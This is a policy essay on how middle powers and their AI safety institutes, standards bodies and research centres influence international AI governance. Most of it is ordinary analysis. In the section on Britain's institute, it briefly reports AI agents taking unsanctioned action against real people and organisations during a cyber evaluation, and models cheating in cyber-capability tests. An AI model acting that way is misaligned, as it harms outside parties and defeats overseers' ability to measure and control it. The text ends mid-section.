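# Institutional capacity and the influence of middle powers in international AI safety governance

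## What is a middle power in AI, and where are the international rules made?

International AI governance is the loose collection of treaties, technical standards, codes of conduct and testing practices through which governments try to manage AI across borders. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Nearly all of the few companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, are American or Chinese. Computing power is also concentrated in these two countries. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

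Other countries also take part in writing the rules. They host summits, negotiate treaties, sit on standards committees and in some cases run government laboratories that test the models. Commentators call the more powerful of these countries middle powers, and disagree about how much they can change and what gives them influence. One possible source of influence is institutional capacity, meaning state bodies with the mandate, staff, money, technical means and continuity to take part in rule-making and act on the result. Answering these questions requires a strict definition of influence. A country has influence when an agenda, a text, a test method or a developer's conduct changes in a way that it would not have changed without that country, so attending a meeting or signing a declaration is not enough.

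### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some define it by material and military strength, others by regional weight, conduct in multilateral institutions or how a government describes itself (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Defining middle powers by conduct is awkward here, because if they are by definition states that work hard inside international institutions, it is unsurprising that they get their results that way.

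Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. The analyst Anton Leicht applied it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, uses it for countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. Schwab and colleagues define a middle power by its position. It currently has no frontier developer, so it cannot set rules at the stage where a company builds a model. Its market, regional influence or own rule-making still gives it some say over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. Schwab and colleagues do not use a test of wealth because it would leave out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and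 Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

Of these, the positional definition is the best for a question about influence, because it specifies what a country lacks (a developer it can command) and depends little on how well its institutions work. However, a country can qualify partly through its regulatory activity, so the definition indirectly includes some institutional capacity.

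France and Canada are borderline cases because each has a company, Mistral AI and Cohere respectively, that trains and releases general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues count both countries as middle powers because, on outside estimates, neither company had by 30 July 2026 trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold above which California's Senate Bill 53 treats a model as a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk above a threshold ten times lower, 10²⁵ operations, and by that measure France or Canada might look like the home of a frontier developer. If the threshold for middle powers stays at 10²⁶, companies well behind the leaders will pass it as computing gets cheaper, and the group will shrink without any shift in real power.

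South Korea is also hard to classify. Its science ministry credits the country with eight notable AI models in 2025, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). South Korea is a distant third by that measure, but a technically skilled middle power if only frontier models count.

The United Kingdom is the hardest country to classify. British ministers now call it a middle power. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, put Britain alongside France, Germany and Canada. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading developers, has its headquarters in London, but Britain still counts as a middle power because DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a Californian company. Even so, DeepMind has offices and many of its staff in Britain, which gives the British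 government, at least in principle, ways to put pressure on it that the Kenyan and Canadian governments lack.

The European Union creates a risk of double counting because it is a bloc whose members include middle powers in their own right. Schwab and colleagues map it as their twentieth jurisdiction, alongside France and Germany. The Union and France both belong to the international network of safety institutes. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the Union has no vote and its member countries vote individually. Any tally of seats therefore depends on whether Europe is counted once or many times.

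The choice of which countries count as middle powers can decide the result. Britain convened the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) traces the safety institutes back to that summit. Including Britain gives the sample at least one conspicuous case in which strong institutions and visible influence go together. If Britain is excluded, the evidence has to come from countries such as Canada, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, none of which started a summit series.

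There is also no obvious place to draw the line lower down. Schwab and colleagues scored the jurisdictions in their study on six equally weighted clusters of indicators, including economic weight, computing and other resources, diplomatic agility and participation in AI governance. The scores run from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, with no gap wider than 0.55 between adjacent scores. Both countries count as middle powers by this measure, but the same strategy is unlikely to suit them equally.

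### The state bodies that take part

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes typically produce findings about particular models, such as whether a model gives real help to someone breaking into a computer network. To test a model before release, an institute needs access that usually only the developer can grant. Tanner and colleagues report that the American centre announced pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

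A standards agency gathers a country's experts and publishes technical guidance. Where it is also the national standards body, it represents the country in ISO and votes there. Its documents set out how any organisation should test, document or manage an AI system, so its staff can do their work without seeing unreleased models. They may spend years on a single document. Some standards agencies, such as Britain's BSI and Germany's DIN, are private organisations with official recognition.

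A public research centre is a state-funded scientific institution that produces knowledge, develops methods and trains people. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, for example, is working with Sony, Honda and others to build AI models for robotics. Such a centre has no standing duty to test a given company's model or to represent the country in a committee. It influences rule-making when its methods are used in tests or standards, or when its researchers join the bodies that write them.

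A single organisation can do more than one of these jobs. The American safety institute sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so the same agency tests models and publishes guidance on measuring them. None of the three jobs includes a regulator's power to order a company to change what it does. Schwab and colleagues found that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the European Union legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

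### Where the rules are made

No single organisation is in charge of international AI rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both called for a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and colleagues argued in early 2025 that having many forums was a strength because, as with the internet, connected centres can move at different speeds and a failure at one does not stop the others. Their argument concerned the system as a whole. A single middle power has more places to seek influence when there are more forums, but it also needs more staff to cover them, and a ministry with two AI specialists cannot follow six processes.

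**The AI summits** are meetings of governments, with company executives and researchers as guests. The first was at Bletchley Park, followed by summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the next will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Heads of government or ministers represent their countries, and the host has the largest say over the agenda. Switzerland, for example, wants to use its turn as host to press for the participation of developing countries and for closer links between rule-making and science. The summits usually produce declarations and voluntary pledges by companies, which have political weight at most and are not legally binding.

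Technical agencies, rather than foreign ministries, carry out the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance document. It is voluntary guidance for independent evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and bring out a model's full ability in testing.

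**ISO and IEC.** ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards, and their joint committee, SC 42, writes those on AI. Each country has one seat. In ISO, the national standards body holds that seat and nominates the experts who do the drafting. The standards are voluntary, but they can gain legal force when a legislature cites one in a law or a public buyer writes one into a contract. Europe goes furthest in giving standards a legal role. Its regional standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write standards to support the AI Act, and a company that follows an officially listed one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The first standard from their joint AI committee was approved in 2026. A technical standard can therefore have more practical force than a summit declaration, which is one reason it matters who drafts it.

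The UN has opened two venues on AI, one for independent experts and one for governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions from governments. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left policy recommendations out of the first report because they thought including them would politicise the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the forum for governments. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, academics and civil society. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia were its co-chairs.

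Neither venue can bind a state or a company. The dialogue may also be short-lived, because its present mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has three years. Tanner and colleagues also report that in the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many states, then, want a larger part in AI governance chiefly for access and skills. A middle power that wants to discuss dangerous capabilities at the UN therefore has to win over governments with other priorities.

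**The Council of Europe convention.** The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only binding treaty among the rules covered here. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. Governments negotiate and sign the treaty, but it binds only those that ratify it. It addresses human rights, democracy and the rule of law across AI systems in general and has no special rules for frontier models. Each party may apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures, and no party has to apply the treaty to its national security activities. The treaty therefore applies to a developer only through the domestic law of a country that has ratified it.

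Eleven states from outside the Council took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American, and none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, according to Schwab and colleagues. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, too late to change the text, which was already open for signature.

Japan launched the **Hiroshima Process** during its 2023 presidency of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. The process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop "the most advanced AI systems". Schwab and colleagues call it the first multilateral instrument to set its scope by what a system can do rather than what people use it for. National leaders and ministers take part in the process, but the code is addressed to developers, who choose whether to adopt it and whether to report on how they apply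 it. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample belong to a wider group of supporters, the Friends of the process.

The Hiroshima Process is a plausible case of middle-power influence, because Japan had no frontier developer and chaired the G7 while the text was being written. G7 leaders seem to be paying the process less attention, though. Officials updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at Évian the following month.

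Governments also make bilateral arrangements. In November 2026 Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent under which the UK's institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, are to share methods for testing models and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Cabinet Office, creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, but it depends on each government having a body that can do the sharing.

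### The position in late 2026

The United States and China have each begun to build a coalition of countries around AI. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. After a summit in June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July. At an expert meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants noted that the organization had no Western members and few African ones, and some thought it was more about optics than commitments. Several also said that Pax Silica lacked a public framework or roadmap.

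Kazakhstan has signed up to both, but others may find that harder. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter telling governments that a commitment to Pax Silica is incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it. Brookings points out that the broad wording does not name China and could cover a scheme that middle powers set up purely among themselves.

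Access to the models has also become a worry. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Participants at the expert meeting said that many Pax Silica signatories were seeking reassurance about access. A government that fears losing access has reason to be careful about what it demands from the companies or the US government.

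Binding rules have meanwhile lost some ground. President Trump's order of 2 June on advanced AI sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The European Union has delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The columnist Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), judged that the presidents of the United States, China and Russia agreed on nothing significant when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

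Middle powers have become more vocal in the same months. On 21 September the leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and for shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The first signatories included Norway, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France or Japan. By early November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

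Two days after the appeal, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Amodei asked for evaluation and verification systems that states could use (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). These requests are close to what the twenty leaders wanted, though a company can favour common standards in general and still resist a particular one.

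Governments outside the West wanted different things from new rules. Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported slowing frontier development but warned that this could become "a new form of gatekeeping", Jahangir and Hendrix write in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026).

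## Why might an institution carry more weight than an expert?

An appeal for mandatory testing, such as the one twenty leaders issued in September 2026, leaves most practical decisions open, including what a test measures, who may run it and which result counts as a failure. These decisions fall to technical committees and working groups that ministers rarely attend. Political scientists began studying who gets their way in such groups long before AI was an issue. They looked at product standards, securities, medicines and the ozone layer, so their findings apply to AI only by analogy.

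### Domestic institutions and international rules

In *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, a chapter of *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Büthe and Mattli expect a country with a coordinated, hierarchical domestic standards system to do better in ISO and IEC because of how the two organisations work. A standard goes through a series of increasingly specific drafts, and committees do not reopen a settled point unless the members reject the whole draft, so a country that hears of a project late finds its scope already fixed. The committees also work by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition, and an objection needs a technical reason. If a country's firms contradict one another, the other members have no clear national objection to accommodate.

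To influence an international standard, a country needs early information and a way to settle its differences at home. Most European countries have a single national standards body, with layers much like ISO's, that passes news to firms and takes one national position back to ISO. The United States has several hundred competing standards organisations that tend to share news of international projects only with their own members.

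Büthe and Mattli (2010) tested this in *Standards for global markets* with a survey, conducted in 2001 and 2002, of standards managers in five industries, including medical devices and steel, in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. The response rate was 32 per cent, giving 1,385 observations. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which a firm can still affect the text, 83 per cent of European firms typically knew about a new standard, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of American firms. With export orientation, firm size, switching costs and other factors held constant, a European firm was about seven percentage points more likely than an American one to be "often" involved in writing international standards. Sixteen per cent of European firms often asked their national standards body to step in for them, compared with 3 per cent of American firms.

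The survey provides good evidence that coordinated systems spread information and draw firms in, but weaker evidence that this changes the standards. Firms with more frequent involvement reported more success, but the evidence that involvement caused it comes largely from their written comments. The survey also compares one country with a continent. Part of Europe's advantage might come from its countries having many votes in ISO and being able to agree on a common position beforehand in their regional bodies, whereas a single middle power has one vote, however good its standards body is.

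The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), in which Büthe and Mattli summarise surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews, compares private accounting rules with product standards. American interests tend to win in finance, where the American institutions are the coordinated ones, while European interests tend to win in product standards. American wealth is the same in both sectors, so wealth alone cannot explain the difference. But Büthe and Mattli also found that states played little part in either sector. Their argument is about how well a country organises its experts and firms, and a government laboratory is only one way of doing that.

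The state matters much more in the work of David Bach and Abraham Newman. Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, accept that a large market gives a country power, because foreign firms want to sell there. They argue that this power stays latent until regulators can use it. Regulatory capacity, as they define it, is the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce a set of domestic market rules. They model it as a product:

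capacity = expertise × coherence × power to impose sanctions

Coherence here means that one agency has clear authority over the subject. Because the terms are multiplied, a zero on any of them makes capacity zero, and an agency with balanced scores can have more capacity than one with high but uneven scores. On a scale of zero to five, for example, an agency that scores 3, 3 and 3 gets 27, while one that scores 5, 5 and 1 gets 25.

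Bach and Newman's main case is securities regulation. In 1980 only 11 of 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading. By 1998, after years of American pressure, 83 of 97 did. But between 1983 and 1991, when American regulators began this campaign, the American stock market went from almost five times the size of the main European markets to less than twice their size. Europe's influence grew from the late 1990s, although relative market size hardly changed. Market size explains both changes in influence poorly. Bach and Newman attribute American dominance to the powers and staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

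Under this formula, most AI safety institutes would have regulatory capacity at or near zero, because they have expertise but no power to punish anybody. The formula favours the European Union because it has a large market and a law to enforce. However, Bach and Newman limit their theory to cases where jurisdictions disagree and one wants the others to adjust. A testing method can also spread without sanctions because other laboratories find it useful.

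### Experts and diplomats

Haas (1992) attributes influence to the experts themselves. He defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Governments turn to these experts, often after a crisis, when they do not understand a problem well enough to know their own interests. The experts can then shape what a government wants before bargaining begins.

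Haas thought that experts gain lasting influence through posts in ministries, regulators, advisory bodies and international secretariats, not through knowledge alone. The distribution of power between states still limits what they achieve. Many of the experts who succeed in his theory therefore do so partly because they joined an institution.

Research on middle powers also considers diplomats. In their 1993 book *Relocating Middle Powers*, Cooper, Higgott and Nossal studied Australia and Canada and identified middle powers by what they do. *Middle Powers and the Behavioural Model* (Efstathopoulos, 2018) summarises the three strategies the book described: concentrating on a niche, building coalitions with like-minded states, and making up for limited material resources with "intellectual and entrepreneurial leadership". Intellectual leadership here means supplying ideas, and entrepreneurial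 leadership means finding allies to get them adopted. Both depend on skilled people who can work on a subject for a long time, but neither requires a state laboratory.

The book's cases were rich, stable allies of the United States, and Higgott, who co-wrote it, has since become more sceptical. Higgott (2026) called the classic picture of middle powers as good international citizens overstated from the start and now outdated, and argued that today's middle powers hedge between the United States and China issue by issue. Efstathopoulos would reserve the label "middle power" for states that secure the outcomes they want. That definition is reasonable in general, but it would spoil a study of influence because it would exclude the countries that tried and failed.

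### From a proposal to a working rule

These theories suggest six advantages an institution may have over a lone expert. They are easiest to see by tracing a hypothetical rule for testing whether a model helps people break into computer networks.

An international rule on AI safety begins as an informal proposal. When an institute keeps staff on the subject between meetings, they hear about the proposal early and remember why a similar one failed two years before. An individual expert can know these things too, but that knowledge is lost when the expert changes jobs.

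A country needs an agreed position before drafting starts. Its interior ministry may want a strict test, its industry ministry a cheap one and its universities a public one. A body responsible for the subject can bring them together and settle on a position. Bach and Newman's point about coherence applies here, since foreign governments have little reason to accommodate an agency whose rivals at home want something else. Creating an institute does not guarantee agreement, however, and may make the rivalry worse.

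A mandate to speak for the state becomes useful once bargaining begins. A delegate with a mandate can accept a weaker clause on reporting in return for a stronger one on access, and the other delegates can expect the deal to hold. An expert without a mandate can persuade people but can't offer concessions on the state's behalf.

ISO and IEC committees require technical reasons for objections. An institute that objects to a proposed test can give one if it has run the test on several models and found that small changes in the prompt reverse the result. A well-funded university group could do the same experiment, so this advantage depends on having a laboratory, whoever owns it.

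An institution may see confidential evidence that an individual expert cannot. A developer may show an unreleased model to a public body with secure premises and legal duties of secrecy but refuse to show it to a visiting professor, and an intelligence agency may do the same with details of a real attack. The institute's delegate then knows about weaknesses that the other participants have not seen. None of the older theories directly covers this advantage. Its drawback is that the delegate may be unable to reveal the evidence and has to ask the others to trust them.

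Finally, someone has to carry out what is agreed at the meeting. *Governing Lipitor and Listerine* (Bach and Newman, 2008) compares international cooperation on medicines and cosmetics. The United States, Europe and Japan all had capable medicines regulators, which from the 1990s wrote common guidelines on nearly sixty topics. The American cosmetics industry, by contrast, largely regulated itself. Regulators from the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada set up a cosmetics forum in 1999, but it met only three times and produced very little before a relaunch in 2007. The same governments cooperated far better where each had a body that could put the results into practice.

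The mandate is the only one of these advantages that strictly has to come from the state. Experts, universities and private standards bodies can have some of the others, and a badly funded institute may have almost none of them.

### Four degrees of representation

Countries take part in AI rule-making through four kinds of people. The first is an expert serving in a personal capacity, like the members of the UN's scientific panel. The second is an expert named by a government, who may report back to the ministry that chose them but usually keeps a job elsewhere and cannot commit the country. The third is a diplomat without technical support, who can commit the country within their instructions but depends on other people to explain what a clause would do. The fourth is a staff member sent by a technical institution, who has a mandate and the support of colleagues and a laboratory or drafting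 team.

| Who takes part | Can commit the state? | Continuity between meetings | Own technical evidence | Can apply the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in a personal capacity | No | Depends on the person | From his or her own research | No |
| Expert named by a government | Rarely | Until the appointment ends | From the expert's employer | No |
| Diplomat without technical support | Yes, within instructions | Through the ministry's files | No | Only through another body |
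| Technical institution | Within its mandate | Yes | Yes, if it has the staff | Yes, in its own work |

The degrees are hard to rank because a diplomat has more authority than an expert whom a government has named, but usually understands the subject less. Countries also combine them, so it is fairest to compare what different countries send to the same forum. When an expert serves in a personal capacity, their influence may not be their country's. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, works in Montreal, but if the panel changes how governments see a risk, that does not necessarily mean Canada has influenced them.

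### What would count as evidence

Influence is hard to prove because nobody can observe what would have happened without the country in question. Haas proposed a laborious alternative in which researchers establish who the experts were and what they believed, trace their dealings with decision-makers, identify the credible outcomes that their work ruled out, and check other explanations. The researchers also compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and the periods before and after the experts became active.

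South Korea's institute might, for example, propose a clause requiring testers to repeat each test in several languages. The evidence that it influenced the final text would be strong if earlier drafts had no such clause, a dated Korean proposal introduced it, another government argued against it and the final text kept it. The evidence would be stronger if laboratories elsewhere then changed their practice. Opposition matters because a proposal that everybody already favoured would probably have been adopted anyway. A seat, a chairing role or a mention in the acknowledgements shows only that a country had an opportunity to influence the text. Similar wording in a national and an international document is also weak evidence, since either may have been copied from the other.

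Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people involved with AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and noted that many standards organisations publish very little about who proposed a standard or took part in drafting it. They add that guidance from safety institutes often works much like a formal standard. A country may therefore shape practice without appearing in any ISO committee's records, and a count of committee seats would miss that influence.

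Even a clear association between institutions and influence would have several other possible explanations. Rich countries can afford travel, translators and large embassies as well as laboratories. Büthe and Mattli note that members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, staff the great majority of chairs and secretariats in ISO and IEC. Market size gives companies more reason to listen to the European Union than to Kenya. Alliances also matter. China is outside the network of safety institutes, so a country's relations with Washington may help explain both whether it belongs to the network and how much others listen to it.

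Reverse causation is harder to deal with. Organisers may invite an influential country first, and its government may then set up an institute to have somebody to send. In medicines the order is clear, because Congress gave the American regulator its authority in 1938, decades before the international guidelines. Bach and Newman stress that capacity takes years to build and usually predates the problem governments end up using it for. There was no such interval in AI, where the first institutes and the first summit both date from 2023. In Britain the same government was behind both, and its political interest in AI may have produced the institute as well as the influence.

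Statistics will not reliably separate these causes with only about twenty middle powers to compare. It is more promising to compare one country across several forums, or before and after it opened an institute or cut an institute's budget. The country's wealth and alliances then stay roughly constant, although its political interest may not.

### The case for independent experts

There are good reasons to think that an official position matters less than knowledge and a reputation for independence. ISO committees can overrule a government's objection if it lacks a technical basis. An institute's findings may also look like its government's policy presented as science, whereas a scientist who contradicts his or her own side is hard to dismiss. In Haas's case study on the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists employed by a company stuck to their conclusions against its immediate economic interest.

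Experts have also shaped agreements on matters far more dangerous than product standards. Adler (1992) traced how the ideas of arms-control specialists became a basis for American negotiations with the Soviet Union and then led to the ABM regime, which limited defences against ballistic missiles. But those ideas reached Moscow as a negotiating position because a very powerful government had adopted them. A Canadian or Kenyan expert with an equally good idea would need to convince a ministry at home, or foreign governments, before the idea had the same effect.

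It is also hard to know how often experts succeed. Cross (2013) observed in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research after Haas looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Researchers are more likely to choose a case in which experts seem to have mattered. Leaders also sometimes pick advisers who already agree with them, and those advisers then justify a decision the leaders would have made anyway.

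Independent experts probably have their best chance to influence policy early, while governments are still unsure what the problem is. Institutions have more to offer once there is a text to negotiate and a method to apply. In AI, both stages are happening at once, as governments are drafting testing guidance while scientists still disagree about what the tests show.

### Opacity and the power to verify

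More recently, *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that the opacity of large AI models makes institutions more important. Even someone with full access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Existing methods of explanation mostly produce plausible accounts after the fact, and different methods can give conflicting accounts of the same output. Companies and governments also have commercial and security reasons to keep models closed.

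Regulators stop asking for a full explanation of how an AI system works and rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and required disclosures. Tran compares this with medicines, which regulators approve after trials and then monitor, without always knowing how a drug works. Authority then moves from the engineers who built the system to whoever controls how it is verified. Since the United States and China cannot credibly check each other's claims, a technically capable country with ties to both could act as a broker, certifying systems and translating between their rules.

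Tran's three example countries fit the argument unevenly. Singapore, the best fit, published a framework for governing AI in 2019, has revised it since, and offers certification and auditing procedures meant to work alongside several other countries' rules. South Korea's leverage, in Tran's account, comes mainly from making memory chips that both great powers need, and its strategy is to delay choosing between them. India used its G20 presidency in 2023 to turn discussion towards development and inclusion, which is agenda-setting and involves no verification. Tran does not claim to offer a fully specified causal theory, and the cases do not show either great power accepting a middle power's certificate for a frontier model.

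Medicines are also an imperfect comparison. A drug regulator can keep a product off the market until the company hands over its trial data, but a safety institute usually has no such power. If the developer decides which version the institute sees, for how long and with what tools, the developer keeps much of the authority that Tran describes.

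## What can the state bodies that middle powers have built actually do?

Britain opened its AI Security Institute in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024, France and India in 2025, and Australia announced an institute late that year. Kenya belongs to the international network of institutes but is not among the eleven jurisdictions where Schwab and colleagues found an evaluation body. The institutes have similar names but do different work. Most rules that could force a company to act lie outside the institutes, as the table shows for the end of July 2026.

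| Country | Launched | Government's main approach to testing | What could compel a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2023 | Its institute tests frontier models that developers agree to submit | No evaluation law; the institute has no statutory mandate |
| Canada | 2024 | State research and a growing testing function | No evaluation law; a voluntary code |
| Japan | 2024 | State testing by agreement, and checks in public procurement | Procurement conditions, for sellers to the government |
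| South Korea | 2024 | Assessment duties on companies | The AI Framework Act |
| Singapore | 2024 | Published methods and toolkits | No evaluation law |
| France | 2025 | Coordination of existing state bodies | The EU AI Act |
| India | 2025 | Published guidelines | No evaluation law |
| Australia | Announced 2025 | Checks on AI that public agencies use | Mainly rules for the agencies themselves |
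| Kenya | No institute | A national strategy and a draft law | Nothing until parliament passes the bill |

None of the national institutes has enforcement powers, not even Britain's, which has specialist staff. Of the eleven evaluation bodies, only the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can act on what it finds. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. However, the Office is short of staff, and Schwab and colleagues cite research suggesting that it has too few resources for this mandate. It pays METR, a non-profit evaluator, to help it develop methods for assessing loss of control.

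The main finding of Schwab and colleagues' mapping is that no jurisdiction outside the European Union places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but South Korea is a partial exception. Their detailed results list Article 30 of Korea's 2025 Framework Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. Korea also singles out a narrow class of high-performance models. To qualify, a model must have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training and must also meet a state-of-the-art test and a severity test.

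Japan shows that a government can put pressure on companies without a statute. Its 2026 procurement guideline makes suppliers of generative AI complete check sheets, and it calls for verification before release and again after a major model update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". This pressure works best on companies that want to sell to the Japanese government or have other business with the ministry issuing the guidance, so a San Francisco developer with little such business has less reason to comply.

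### A laboratory, a coordinating office and a research hub

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and access to leading models before their release. According to the institute's updates from May 2024, its technical team had just passed 30 researchers at that time. The institute also has priority use of national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so it can run large tests without paying commercial rates for all its computing.

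The institute's budget is less secure than its own page suggests. DSIT (2025) gave £66 million for 2025/26 but planned £60 million for each of the following four years, a cut of about 9 per cent. The flat sum will also buy less each year as prices and salaries rise. The department intended the money to keep current operations going. For comparison, it planned to spend £131 million in 2026/27 on the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards.

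By running its own tests, the institute learns about testing as well as about models. In 2026 its researchers found cheating in all of their evaluations of cyber capabilities. They also showed that a model's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power during a task. A delegate who knows this can explain why a guideline on testing should specify a computing budget and require evaluators to check how a model reached its answer. The institute also publishes some of its software, including the evaluation toolkit Inspect, so laboratories elsewhere can adopt its methods without a formal agreement.

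A laboratory that tests dangerous capabilities can also cause harm. In July 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten runs. By October it had changed its security arrangements and acknowledged that work remained. A government that copies the British design therefore needs people who can contain a model as well as people who can measure it.

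The French government created INESIA, its institute for evaluating AI and studying AI security, in January 2025 to coordinate existing bodies. These include the national cybersecurity agency, the national metrology laboratory and Inria, the national research institute for digital science. The government did not give INESIA a separate legal structure. When Britain wanted a French partner in February 2024, it had turned to Inria.

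This design is quick to set up because the staff and laboratories already exist. It may also help a country agree on a position, which Büthe and Mattli consider very useful in standards committees. But each member has its own budget and priorities. If the cybersecurity agency is responding to an attack on a hospital, for example, its specialists are unlikely to have time to test a new model.

Canada's arrangement is closer to a research hub. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that one body runs academic research programmes and another carries out research that the government directs. A hub can draw on university researchers who would never take a civil service job, and it leaves the country with trained people even if one project fails. However, academics need to publish, and a grant for basic research does not oblige anyone to test a particular model in the ten days before its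 release. Developers may also be reluctant to share unreleased models with several university departments.

Canada seems to have noticed the gap. Its National Research Council recently advertised for a function to evaluate frontier models, and the government committed to expanding the institute in its 2026 strategy, *AI for All*. The same expert did not expect a general AI law, since the government's priority is commercialisation. The expert also thought the voluntary code had little influence because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

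Most countries mix these designs. Britain's laboratory also funds outside researchers. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended, announced 60 grants. Singapore puts more of its effort into publishing methods, and its AI Verify toolkit is one of the few in the mapping to name specific technical attacks. Singapore's government has also promised to test frontier models itself. A small country may achieve more by publishing methods than by running a small laboratory, provided that others use the methods.

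### From a test result to a developer's risk rating

A state body has no power over a developer's risk rating, but its findings can be relevant to that rating. OpenAI rates its models under a company policy called the Preparedness Framework, and a model meets the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity if it satisfies either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

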